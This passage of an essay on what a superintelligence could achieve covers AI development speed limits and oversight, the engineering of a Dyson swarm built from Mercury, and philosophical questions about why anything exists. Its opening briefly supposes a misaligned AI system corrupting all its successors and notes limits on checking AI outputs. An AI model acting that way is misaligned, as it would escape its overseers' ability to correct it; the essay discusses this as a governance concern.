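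Limits on speed are more helpful because they give people time to notice problems and respond. But growth can be slow enough to avoid an explosion and still be too fast for safety. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Capabilities might then advance faster than safety research and public debate. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from minor accidents, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. A single misaligned system (one with harmful goals) could also corrupt all its successors.

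For these reasons, Ord suggests that governments or companies might set speed limits or require pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and that AI companies should report their generation times. If generation time had a natural minimum, such rules would be easier to apply, since regulators would have at least that long to examine each new system.

Logical limits also apply to the people overseeing an AI. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever produce a harmful output. Developers can avoid this problem by using only programs they know how to check, but this means giving up any more capable system they cannot check.

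## What building a Dyson sphere would take

A system far below any physical limit on capability would still need material, energy and time to build something large. The Dyson sphere is a useful test case because the physics is well understood, so others can check the arithmetic. The Sun supplies far more energy than construction would need. The main difficulty is building an industry that can multiply on another planet.

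### Dyson's proposal

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson looked for a way to detect civilisations that don't send signals. He assumed they would keep growing until they ran short of matter or energy, and used our solar system as an example. Its largest accessible supplies of matter and energy are the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, and the light of the Sun.

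Industry that grew by 1% a year would be a trillion times larger within 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would take about 10³⁷ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Jupiter's material would make a shell two to three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. The shell would be at 200 to 300 K and glow in infrared light that telescopes could look for.

The paper was a guide for astronomers and contained no building plan. Dyson later called the idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

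### Why a swarm works better than a shell

Dyson proposed a swarm of objects on independent orbits, as he clarified in a reply to readers who had imagined a solid shell. He wrote that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible". *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) explains the problems with a solid design.

Nothing would hold a uniform shell in place around its star. The star's pull on one side of the shell exactly cancels its pull on the other, even when the star is off-centre, and the pressure of its light cancels in the same way. After a small push, the shell would drift until it hit the star.

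The shell would also buckle. A stationary shell does not orbit, so each part has to hold up its neighbours against the star's gravity, like the stones of a dome. To avoid buckling, the material needs a stiffness (elastic modulus) of roughly

E ≥ GMρ/d,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the star's mass, ρ is the material's density and d is the shell's thickness. For a shell around the Sun that is ten metres thick and as dense as water, this is about 10²² pascals. The strongest known material falls short by nine orders of magnitude.

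The engineer Colin McInnes is more hopeful in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025). He finds that a rigid shell can keep its position around the lighter of two bodies that orbit each other. But the Sun is much heavier than any of its planets, so this result doesn't apply to a shell around the Sun. McInnes also calculates that graphene has about a seventh of the strength such a shell would need, and suggests that motors might correct dents before they spread.

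A swarm avoids both problems. Each collector is in free fall around the Sun, so it needs only enough strength to hold itself together, and the first one can supply power before anyone builds the second.

### The plan to take Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, planned a swarm as part of a larger argument that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They chose Mercury for the material because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Their plan is a loop:

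1. Build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. Use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space with mass drivers, which are long electromagnetic launchers.
3. Turn the material into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, and place them in orbit around the Sun.
4. Beam the collectors' power back to Mercury, mine faster, and repeat.

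"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power, and that a tenth of this power goes into launching material while the rest goes into processing or is lost. It also assumes that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years. With these figures, Mercury would be completely taken apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

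The finished swarm would cover a sphere with an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Half of Mercury's mass would provide 3.9 kilograms for each square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors would supply 3 billion watts, of which 300 million would go into launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules. The launchers could therefore lift 33 kilograms per second, or a million tonnes a year, enough for 134 square kilometres of collectors. At that rate, a collector could launch the material for another of the same size in less than three days, but the new collector would take five years to start work.

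### Where the time goes

The energy needed to take a planet apart follows from its gravity. Removing a thin layer of mass dm from a ball of mass m and radius r takes Gm dm/r. If the planet has uniform density, adding up the layers gives

energy = 3GM²/5R,

where M and R are the planet's original mass and radius. For Mercury this is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, just under 80 minutes of the Sun's full output. In the plan only a thirtieth of the captured sunlight goes into launching, so a complete swarm would need about 40 hours. The first square kilometre of panels, working alone, would need 190 trillion years. Almost all of the construction time therefore goes into growing from a small start.

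If the collecting area doubles every D years, the time to completion is

T = D × log₂(final area ÷ starting area).

Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings. Each square kilometre in use supplies enough material for another 134 a year, and that material takes five years to become working collectors, so the area eventually doubles about every eight and a half months. At that rate, the last collector starts work after 39 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 years is shorter mainly because it covers only the time until Mercury is used up, five years before the last collectors are ready. The table shows how the total changes.

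| Doubling time | Start with 1 m² | Start with 1 km² | Start with 1,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8½ months | 53 years | 39 years | 32 years |
| 2 years | 150 years | 110 years | 91 years |
| 10 years | 750 years | 550 years | 450 years |
| 70 years (Dyson's 1% a year) | 5,300 years | 3,900 years | 3,200 years |

The doubling time affects the total construction time much more than the initial number of panels does. Starting with a thousand times more panels saves only ten of the 55 doublings, while halving the doubling time halves the total time. To save as much time by starting with more panels, the builders would need an initial 200 million square kilometres of them, nearly three times the surface area of Mercury.

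The doubling time depends mostly on the five-year wait. If the wait were 50 years, the area would double every five years and the project would take nearly three centuries. The energy needed to launch each collector matters less. If it were a hundred times higher, the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years and the project would take about 130 years.

An energy increase of that size is plausible, because the 9 million joules per kilogram covers only the escape from Mercury. To catch light going in every direction, many collectors need orbits steeply tilted relative to Mercury's. Tilting an orbit by 60 degrees takes a velocity change equal to Mercury's speed around the Sun, about 47 kilometres per second, or 1.1 billion joules per kilogram. Very light collectors could avoid much of this energy use by changing course with the pressure of sunlight.

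### Launch, heat and repair

Nobody has launched material at anything like the rate the plan requires. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), anticipates reusable rockets that could put millions of tonnes into orbit each year. The Mercury plan starts at about a million tonnes a year, but by its last four years it has to launch more than a trillion tonnes every second. Mercury's weaker gravity and lack of air would help, but no one has built a mass driver that sends cargo into space.

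At that pace waste heat becomes a serious problem, though Armstrong and Sandberg mention it only as a worry about cooling the planet's core. If the launchers turned a tenth of the launch energy into heat at the surface, that heat would raise Mercury's surface to about 4,300 K over four years, well above the boiling point of iron. If the machinery could tolerate 1,000 K and the surface were the only radiator, shedding the same heat would take about 1,400 years. Better launchers or large radiators in space would shorten this, but the last few years of the plan still look far too fast.

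Lighter collectors would help more. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The films alone would use about 0.2% of the available metal, so even with heavy struts the builders might need only a small part of Mercury. Armstrong said in a talk that taking Mercury apart is the conservative assumption, because it doesn't rely on super-materials that don't exist yet.

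The collectors would also be hot. A complete swarm can lose heat only outwards, and at Mercury's distance it would settle at about 630 K. Ordinary electronics would fail at that temperature, so the computers would have to be farther from the Sun.

The swarm would need new collectors for as long as anyone wanted its power. If each collector covered one square kilometre and lasted 30 years, the swarm would need 44 million replacements every second. An industry that could build the swarm in a few decades could probably also replace it in a few decades, using old collectors as raw material.

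For a full Dyson sphere, Mercury's stronger sunlight probably outweighs the difficulty of getting there, but Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, an undergraduate study, prefers to start at Mars. Mercury's surface swings between 449 and −170 °C, and spacecraft need far more fuel to reach it. Iron makes up only about 1% of its crust because most of it is in the core, so the first collectors would have to use other materials, such as aluminium and silicon. But sunlight at Mars is 23 times weaker than at Mercury, and Smith's swarm of 5.5 billion satellites is designed only to match the 18 trillion watts that humanity used in 2019, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output.

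### Keeping the swarm from destroying itself

Armstrong and Sandberg treat collisions as a manageable problem, since collectors have plenty of power for small course corrections. More recent work shows how much depends on those corrections. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long a swarm would last if its guidance failed and its orbits became random. For a thick, fully mixed swarm, a collector's average time to its first collision is about

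t = P/(2πF),

where P is the time one orbit takes and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months.

The swarm would fail much sooner than that. Collectors on crossing orbits would collide at tens of kilometres per second, so even a small fragment could destroy a collector and create many more fragments. Lacki calculates that this cascade would destroy a complete swarm in a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a full swarm on random orbits "would immediately self-destruct", and compares the danger to that facing satellites around the Earth.

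Builders could put many collectors on each orbit, one behind another, and arrange the orbits so that none cross, rather than choosing orbits at random. But the pull of planets and the pressure of light slowly disturb any arrangement, and Lacki finds that orbits can begin to cross within millions of years. That is a serious problem for a swarm whose builders have disappeared, but an active civilisation would have plenty of time to make corrections. A sudden failure of guidance is more dangerous, especially if all the collectors run the same faulty software.

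In another design, the "Dyson bubble", the reflectors don't orbit the star. Each is so light that the pressure of sunlight holds it up against gravity. A perfect mirror would need a mass of about 1.5 grams per square metre, roughly 1/2,600 of the mass per square metre available in the Mercury plan. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) shows that such bubbles are normally unstable, but that a dense cloud of reflectors can in principle stabilise itself. Reflectors near the star shade those farther out, so one that drifts outwards gets less light and gravity pulls it back. This result comes from a simplified model, and nobody has made a large mirror that light.

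### Plans for computing in orbit

The closest thing to a swarm that anyone is planning would orbit the Earth. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would serve as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the power of its star.

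The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX now has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), so Starmind would increase that number about ninetyfold.

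SpaceX's million-satellite orbital data center constellation would still be a tiny fraction of a Dyson sphere. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the size of each satellite as 70 to 75 metres. If every satellite were a solid square 75 metres across and always faced the Sun, the constellation would catch 7.7 trillion watts of sunlight, or one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. The real figure would be lower. Reaching a full Dyson sphere would take about 45 more doublings.

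Starmind's satellites could collect hundreds of times as much sunlight as the first panels in the Mercury plan, but they could not begin the same kind of growth, because they all have to come from factories on Earth. This is another reason to care more about the doubling time than the starting capacity.

The project would provide useful practice in managing orbital traffic. SpaceX says that its proposed satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, and that just one of its satellites now in orbit is inactive. The small volume is only mildly reassuring, because collision risk depends on how often orbits cross and how reliably the satellites steer. The low number of inactive satellites is better evidence, although it comes from the company's own filing and covers a system a hundredth the size of the proposed one.

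### Why the project suits an intelligent builder

Most of the work of building a Dyson sphere would be repetition. Once a builder has a working collector and a factory that can make it, the next trillion collectors can be built without new ideas. The design work therefore grows much more slowly than the amount of metal used, and a superintelligence could do most of it before the project became large.

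The builder can also test each part separately, by checking that a mass driver reaches escape speed and running a collector for a year before copying it. If one collector in a hundred fails, engineers can find the cause while only a few thousand exist. They can also correct orbits as they go, so they don't need to forecast the whole project.

The builders of a Dyson swarm can measure their progress in watts. A tenth of the swarm supplies roughly a tenth of the power, so even an abandoned project leaves something useful. Outsiders could check the builders' figures by measuring the infrared light the swarm gives off.

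These advantages are weaker for problems that appear only at full size. By Lacki's formula, each collector in an unguided swarm that intercepts 1% of the Sun's light would collide about once every 16 years, but in a complete swarm it would collide once every two months. A guidance fault could therefore be harmless in a small swarm and disastrous in a large one. Near misses also become more frequent as the swarm grows, so operators could count them as a warning, provided they were willing to stop building when the count rose too fast.

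### Whether industry can run unattended

The most serious objection to the Mercury plan is that nobody has shown that an industry can run and expand without people. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. They also treat energy as the only limit on growth in their calculation. But the mines, refineries, chip factories and launchers would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, whose area grows several hundredfold in the first five-year cycle.

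Living things show that self-copying machinery is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. But an oak grows in soil, water and air that already suit it, and it doesn't need to refine metal or make computer chips. Self-copying machines that could do these things exist only as designs. In 1980, NASA produced a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, and Robert Freitas designed a space probe that would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would gather fuel so slowly. The part of the probe that does the copying would alone weigh 500 tonnes.

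The factories would have to make almost everything they use. Suppose they needed to import one billionth of the swarm's mass from Earth, perhaps as specialised chips. A swarm made from half of Mercury would have a mass of 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms, so the imports would come to 165 billion tonnes. At five million tonnes a year, delivery would take 33,000 years. Lighter collectors would shorten that time a great deal, but an industry that depended on Earth for even a tiny share of its parts could soon stop growing exponentially.

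A superintelligence would be well suited to designing such an industry, and it could replace the human operators and repair crews that today's factories need. It would still have to test how its machines wear, jam and overheat on Mercury, and some of those tests would take years. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicating machines and AI to arrive within the next few millennia. Their 31-year timeline starts only once that technology works and the first square kilometre of panels is in place.

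## Why questions about being resist an answer

Philosophers disagree about what an answer to a question about being would look like, whereas the builders of a Dyson sphere would know what they were trying to make and could measure how much of it was working. Philosophers also disagree about why they don't have an answer yet. Some think that explanation has to stop somewhere, or that no evidence could decide between the rival answers. Others blame the limits of human concepts, or think the questions are confused. It is also possible that people haven't finished the work. How much a superintelligence could add depends on which of these explanations is right, and that may differ from question to question.

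### Three questions

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz set out the principle of sufficient reason in *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason*. According to this principle, for every truth, someone who understood things well enough could give a reason why it is so and not otherwise. He thought the first question to ask, given this principle, is why there is something rather than nothing, since it would be simpler and easier for nothing to exist.

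"Nothing" can mean several things. In *Why Is There Something, Rather Than Nothing?* (2018), the physicist Sean Carroll separates the question of why space contains any matter from the question of why there is space, or any reality at all. Physicists sometimes say that there is something because "nothing is unstable", but by "nothing" they mean a state of quantum fields with no particles, so the fields and their laws already exist. In *Why Is There Anything at All?*, a 1996 symposium with E. J. Lowe, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks why there is anything concrete, such as a particle, a mind or a region of space. He leaves out numbers because he thinks they would exist no matter what.

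A second question is what exists fundamentally. In *When Are Objects Parts?*, van Inwagen (1987) raised one precise part of it, the special composition question of when several objects make up a further object, as bricks can make up a house. More exactly, some objects compose a thing if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the thing overlaps at least one of them. Van Inwagen asks you to imagine that you are omnipotent, and then asks what you would have to do to some objects to make them compose something. You could move quarks and stars wherever you liked and might still not know whether you had made a new thing or only rearranged the old ones.

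Suppose six blocks with no smaller parts float in empty space. Four touch in a chain, and the other two touch each other. The number of objects present depends on when several things compose a larger one.

| When two or more objects compose something | Objects present |
|---|---|
| Never | 6 |
| When they touch | 13 |
| Always | 63 |

Suppose four blocks touch in a chain and two others touch each other. If touching is enough for objects to compose another object, there are seven extra objects: three pairs, two triples and the whole chain, plus the separate pair. If any objects compose something, however they are arranged, every selection of blocks is an object, which makes 2⁶ − 1 = 63, including the six single blocks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* calls this view universalism, and the view that objects never compose anything nihilism. Van Inwagen rejects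 the view that touching is enough, because two people who shake hands do not seem to create a third thing that vanishes when they let go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects*, he later decided that objects compose something only when their activities constitute a life, which means there are people and particles but, strictly speaking, no tables.

The third question is why physical processes come with experience, for example why it feels like anything for a brain to tell colours apart, focus attention or report on its own states. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) calls this the hard problem, and calls the questions of how a brain does these things the easy problems. To solve an easy problem, researchers have to find the mechanism responsible, which might take a century or two.

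Chalmers contrasts explaining consciousness with explaining genes. Once biologists had explained how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, nobody could sensibly ask why DNA was also a gene, because a gene is just something that stores and passes on that information. But someone who knew exactly how a brain detects red light and produces the word "red" could still ask why this comes with a sensation of red. Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine the same process without any sensation, so the physical account does not entail the experience.

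### Explanations that run out

Leibniz argued in *The Ultimate Origin of Things* (1697) that an endless past would not explain why the world exists. He imagined a geometry book that had always existed, with each copy made from an earlier one. We can explain any copy by the one before it, but however far back we go, we won't learn why there have always been such books or why they were written this way. He compared the states of the world to these copies, and concluded that the reason for the whole series must lie outside it, in a being that exists necessarily, which he identified with God.

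Van Inwagen agrees that a necessary being, one that could not have failed to exist, would answer the question, because there could not then have been nothing. But he knows of no good argument for such a being, and he rejects the principle of sufficient reason because he thinks it would make every truth necessary. *Ex Nihilo Nihil Fit*, in which Alexander Pruss defends the principle, sets out a version of this objection. It starts with a single statement that combines all the contingent truths, those that could have been false. This statement could also have been false, so by the principle it has an explanation. If the explanation is contingent, it is already part of the statement and has to explain itself. If it is necessary, and guarantees whatever it explains, then the whole statement is necessary too, and nothing could have been different.

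Defenders of the principle can reply that an explanation does not have to guarantee what it explains. Smoking explains why someone developed lung cancer, even though many smokers never do. In the same way, a necessary being might explain the world without making it necessary. This reply preserves the principle but makes it much less appealing, because we can still ask why this world exists rather than another that the same explanation allows.

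In *Why anything?*, Parfit (1998) looks for an explanation that doesn't depend on a being. The whole of reality might have been any of countless ways. In one, nothing exists, and in another, every possible world does. If every possible world did exist, reality would be as full as it could be, which could hardly be chance. It would be more natural to think that reality is this way because this way is the fullest. Parfit calls a feature that explains why reality is as it is a Selector. Other candidates include being the best, the simplest or the most mathematically elegant. Most features are not credible Selectors. For example, if exactly 58 worlds existed, few people would think this was because 58 is the smallest sum of seven different primes.

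A Selector raises the further question of why it rules rather than some other. A higher Selector might settle this, but no Selector can make itself rule, because it settles nothing unless it already rules. Parfit concludes that if there is a highest Selector, its ruling must be a brute fact, with no further explanation.

Carroll arrives at a brute fact more directly. If a creator can exist without a further reason, then so can the universe, and adding a creator explains nothing more. Physics doesn't require an outside cause either. In quantum mechanics, a state is a sum of parts with definite energies, and under the equation for how it changes, each part cycles at a constant rate forever, both forwards and backwards in time. A universe that obeys this equation has no first moment unless its total energy is exactly zero. A zero-energy universe can have a first moment, but its laws can still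 describe it completely without reference to anything outside it.

Parfit argues that an explanation can rest on a brute fact and still explain something, as most scientific explanations do. Where the brute fact comes also matters, because there are countless ways reality could be but only a few plausible Selectors. It would be much less surprising if one of those few happened to rule than if reality happened to be as full as possible for no reason. This seems right, but it still leaves unexplained why that Selector rules.

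Van Inwagen tries to avoid the regress by arguing that, if there could have been nothing, this was as unlikely as anything can be. If reality could have been different at all, there were presumably infinitely many ways it could have been. At most one of them is empty, since there would be nothing to distinguish two empty realities. If all the possibilities are equally likely, each has a probability of zero, including the empty one. (Zero probability does not mean impossible here. A dart has no chance of hitting any particular mathematical point on a board, yet it always hits one.)

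The doubtful step is the assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely. Leibniz's remark about simplicity suggests that an empty reality would be the most likely possibility, and Carlson and Olsson (2001) defend the related view that we have reason to be surprised that anything exists. Van Inwagen answers by imagining a stadium crowd in which each person holds up a red or a white card at random. All white is the simplest pattern, but it is no more likely than any other. But the crowd is there whatever the cards show, and he admits he is unsure whether the reasoning applies when one of the possibilities is that there is no crowd.

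According to *Something Rather Than Nothing* (2021), critics also complain that the argument does not answer the question it was meant to answer. That seems fair, because a high probability would make it unsurprising that something exists but would not give a reason for it. Lowe, in the other half of the symposium, suggests that some concrete things had to exist, though no particular one had to. On this view, numbers exist necessarily but depend on concrete things, so there must always be some concrete things. Anyone who thinks that numbers do not depend on concrete things can reject Lowe's argument.

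If Leibniz was right, someone who understood enough could explain why anything exists, so enough intelligence would answer the question. A superintelligence might also prove what van Inwagen could not, that there had to be something. But if Parfit and Carroll are right, it could at best discover the highest law, and could explain no better than we can why that law holds. It would also struggle to confirm that no further explanation existed, because a brute fact looks just like a fact whose explanation nobody has found yet.

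### Rival answers that fit the same evidence

Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement, but physicists have never agreed on what it describes. Carroll contrasts two of the main views. Both include the wave function, the mathematical object physicists use to calculate the probabilities. In the many-worlds theory, only the wave function exists. It keeps splitting into branches that are in effect separate worlds, so every possible result happens in some branch. The de Broglie–Bohm theory adds particles with definite positions, which the wave function guides, and only one result happens.

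These theories describe very different realities but give the same predictions. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, if the particles start out distributed in the proportions the wave function gives, the law that guides them always keeps their distribution matched to the wave function, so each result occurs exactly as often as ordinary quantum mechanics predicts. Experiments can test some other disagreements about quantum mechanics. Some physicists think that wave functions occasionally collapse by themselves, which would cause tiny effects such as extra heat, and experiments have ruled out some versions of that idea.

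Observation helps even less with the composition question. Someone who believes in tables and someone who believes only in particles arranged in the shape of a table both expect a cup to stay where they put it. Researchers studying consciousness can at least ask people what they feel. But nobody can observe another person's experience directly, and Chalmers accepts that theories of consciousness will always be partly speculative because no conclusive test is possible.

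Parfit says that no fact about our world could refute the view that reality is a brute fact, and that few could refute the view that every possible world exists. Evidence can still make both views less likely. Both lead us to expect a fairly ordinary world, and there are far more ways for laws of nature to be complicated, or to fail now and then, than to be simple and hold everywhere. If physicists found that our laws are very simple and have no exceptions, that would count against both. Carroll makes a similar argument from the size of the universe. We have evidence of more than a trillion galaxies, though life seems to need only a few stars and planets. If every possible world existed, most observers would probably live somewhere much emptier. But this depends on how one counts possible worlds, and Carroll concedes that nobody knows how to do that.

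Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Chalmers proposes a similar approach to one of these questions, judging theories of consciousness by their simplicity, their coherence and their fit with other sciences. But scientists trust simplicity in ordinary science because later observations have so often favoured the simpler theory. If two theories agree about all possible observations, no later observation can show whether simplicity was a good guide.

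People also disagree about which theory is simpler. The many-worlds theory posits fewer kinds of thing than the de Broglie–Bohm theory but vastly more things. Parfit notes that reality would be simplest if nothing existed, while the simplest explanation of reality would be that it has no explanation. He adds that we should not expect simplicity at both levels. Even AIXI's preference for simple theories depends on the choice of programming language.

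A superintelligence could devise new theories and tests, some of which might show that theories that seemed equivalent make different predictions. Once it had established that two theories agree on everything observable, further thought would give it no more evidence for choosing between them. It could still reason better about which concepts and standards to use, but people who preferred different standards would not have to accept its conclusions.

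### Minds without the right concepts

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans can never understand. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the concept of an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It might notice that matter behaves in puzzling ways, but it could never form the idea of an atom. Physics would seem mysterious to it, even though nothing about atoms is miraculous.

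McGinn believes that we are in this position with the link between mind and brain. Some property of the brain must account for consciousness, and we can look for it only in our own experience or in the brain. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on brain cells, and thinking harder about the concept of pain will not reveal this either. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) describes a later version of the argument about the brain, according to which people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, and experience is not a combination of brain parts in this sense.

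The long history of failure is only weak evidence for closure, as McGinn recognises. In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that a true science of matter would always be beyond us, and he seems to have been wrong. Vlerick and Boudry object more specifically that having a true theory is different from finding it intelligible. Someone can fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, although it is false, and scientists might have a true theory of consciousness that makes no intuitive sense to anyone. Our bafflement about mind and brain is evidence that we would find the true theory hard to grasp, but it does not show that we could never write it down.

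McGinn could reply that we lack the concepts needed even to write the theory down. The strength of this reply depends on whether those concepts could be built from mathematics and other ideas we already have. Quantum mechanics gives some reason to hope they could, since physicists make very accurate predictions with it while disagreeing about what it describes.

Because closure is relative to a kind of mind, a differently built mind might escape it. Closer To Truth, a series on science and philosophy, quotes McGinn's later description of the link between mind and brain as "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel", which doesn't rule out another kind of intelligence doing so. A machine that ran human-like thoughts a million times faster would be no closer to solving the problem, but one that formed concepts in a new way might solve it easily. An AI trained on human writing, however,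 could inherit many of our concepts and blind spots.

A machine might also face an obstacle that we don't. McGinn holds that a mind can form concepts only of the kinds of experience it has. Someone blind from birth can't grasp what seeing red is like, and humans can't imagine how a bat experiences echolocation. He adds that a creature without consciousness would not properly appreciate the problem of consciousness. A superintelligence without experience might therefore be worse placed than an ordinary person to understand why experience exists, though one with kinds of experience that we lack might be better placed. Nobody knows whether an AI system would have experience, and that question is part of the same problem.

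If a superintelligence found the answer, it might not be able to explain it to us. If we lack only an intuitive grasp, it could give us a theory that we could write down, apply and test against what people report, even if the theory never made intuitive sense to us. If we lack the concepts altogether, we could no more follow the answer than a five-year-old could follow a lecture on relativity, and we would have to trust that the machine was right. Deutsch, who holds that people can understand anything that has an explanation, would say that this second case never arises.

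### Questions with no fact behind them

Some philosophers think that questions about what exists are badly posed. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap distinguished questions asked within a system of language from questions about the system itself. "Is there a prime number above 100?" is a question within arithmetic, and the rules of arithmetic settle it. "Do numbers really exist?", asked from outside arithmetic, sounds similar, but no rules settle it. Carnap thought the only sensible question left was whether talking about numbers is useful.

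Eli Hirsch applies a similar idea to composition. In his view, the nihilist who counts six objects and the universalist who counts 63 use "there is" in different senses. When the universalist says that there is an object made of the first and fourth blocks, the nihilist can translate this as "there is a first block and there is a fourth block". On this reading, everything each of them says is true in their own language. Amie Thomasson gives a simpler reason to stop arguing. If particles are arranged in the shape of a table, then by the ordinary meaning of "table" there is a table, and there is no deeper fact to discover. Philosophers call views like these ontological deflationism.

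Ontological realists think there is a real question to settle. Theodore Sider argues that some words fit the structure of the world better than others. For example, "grue" applies to things that are green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not observed by then. A language that used "grue" instead of "green" could state all the same facts, but it would group things badly. Sider thinks "there is" also has a meaning that fits the world best, and that philosophers can ask their questions using that meaning. Van Inwagen likewise insists that it is false that objects compose something whenever they touch, and that this is not a matter of convention, though he says he can't derive this from anything more obvious.

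Deflationists can ask how anyone would find out which meaning of "there is" fits best. Sider answers that we should trust the concepts of our best overall theory, as scientists do. But if the rival theories predict the same observations, we must again judge them by simplicity. Deflationism seems convincing for the six blocks, because everyone agrees where each block is and how it will move, and a simple rule translates one description into another.

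The appeal to translation is much less convincing when we ask why there is anything, because no translation turns a reality with nothing concrete in it into one with concrete objects. But that question might be confused in another way. Carroll suggests that although any particular thing might not have existed, it does not follow that reality as a whole might not have existed. If the idea of reality not existing makes no sense, the question rests on a false assumption.

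Scientists have previously tried to explain numbers that turned out to be wrong. Carroll recalls that Johannes Kepler wanted to know why there were exactly six planets, and proposed that the five regular solids fitted between their orbits. There are more than six planets, and their number is partly an accident of how the solar system formed. In the 1930s Arthur Eddington derived a formula for why the fine-structure constant was exactly 1/136. He changed the formula when better measurements came out closer to 1/137, but the constant is not exactly one divided by any whole number.

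Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett have argued similarly that the hard problem will disappear once we have explained everything a brain does, because nothing will remain to explain. They can point to the vitalists, who believed that living things needed a special life force until biochemists showed how cells grow and reproduce without one. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted that mere chemistry could do these things, so their doubts ended when they learned that it could, whereas the hard problem remains even if physical processes can do everything a brain does. He adds that the life force was a hypothesis for explaining something else, while experience is itself what needs explaining. This reply has some force, since whether a dog is in pain doesn't seem to depend on how we use the word "pain".

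If a question is confused, a superintelligence might be the first to show exactly where. It could produce a translation that covered every case in dispute. This would be a discovery, as it was with Kepler's question about the planets, even though the original question would remain unanswered. But astronomers could give up Kepler's question because they had found more planets. To give up the composition question, philosophers would have to agree on whether "there is" has a best meaning, and they disagree about that for much the same reasons they disagree about composition.

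### Unfinished reasoning

There may be no special obstacle. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years before its proof in November 2026, so a long wait does not show that a question has no answer. McGinn describes, then rejects, the optimistic view that the solution might come soon, or might have to wait until the physical sciences are complete or some new Einstein sees the problem differently.

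Philosophers have also made some progress. They know, for example, that if every truth has an explanation that guarantees it, then nothing could have been otherwise. Results like this rule out combinations of views, and a long enough search might leave only one.

Chalmers argues that the past successes of science are not good evidence that the same methods will explain experience, because those successes were explanations of how physical things are structured and what they do. But he does not conclude that the problem is hopeless. In the nineteenth century, physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so they accepted electric charge and new laws as basic. Chalmers proposes to treat experience as basic too, with laws that connect it to physical processes.

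Chalmers suggests that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information a brain can use and report. For example, the colours we see vary in three ways (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system also analyses light along three dimensions. With a complete set of such laws, we might be able to work out which animals and machines have experiences, and what kind. The laws would not explain why there is any experience at all, but Chalmers points out that physics doesn't explain why there is matter either, and nobody considers that a flaw in physics.

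A machine that thought a thousand times faster than people could do a century of philosophy in five weeks, but it would be hard to know when it had finished. A mathematician proves a theorem from axioms that others already accept, so they have to accept the result, whereas philosophers can respond to a valid argument by rejecting a premise. Van Inwagen rejects the principle of sufficient reason because it would make every truth necessary. Baruch Spinoza kept the principle and accepted that nothing could have been different. Both can agree that the argument is valid, and a longer one would not resolve their disagreement unless it started from something they both already believed.

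## Whether a question about being can be computationally hard

A superintelligence would have far more computing power than people do, so it matters whether questions about being are computationally hard. Complexity theory doesn't directly answer this, because it measures how the number of steps grows with input size across infinitely many inputs, and "why does anything exist?" is a single question. Comparing its difficulty with that of building a Dyson sphere therefore requires a different definition of difficulty.

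### Why no single question is computationally hard

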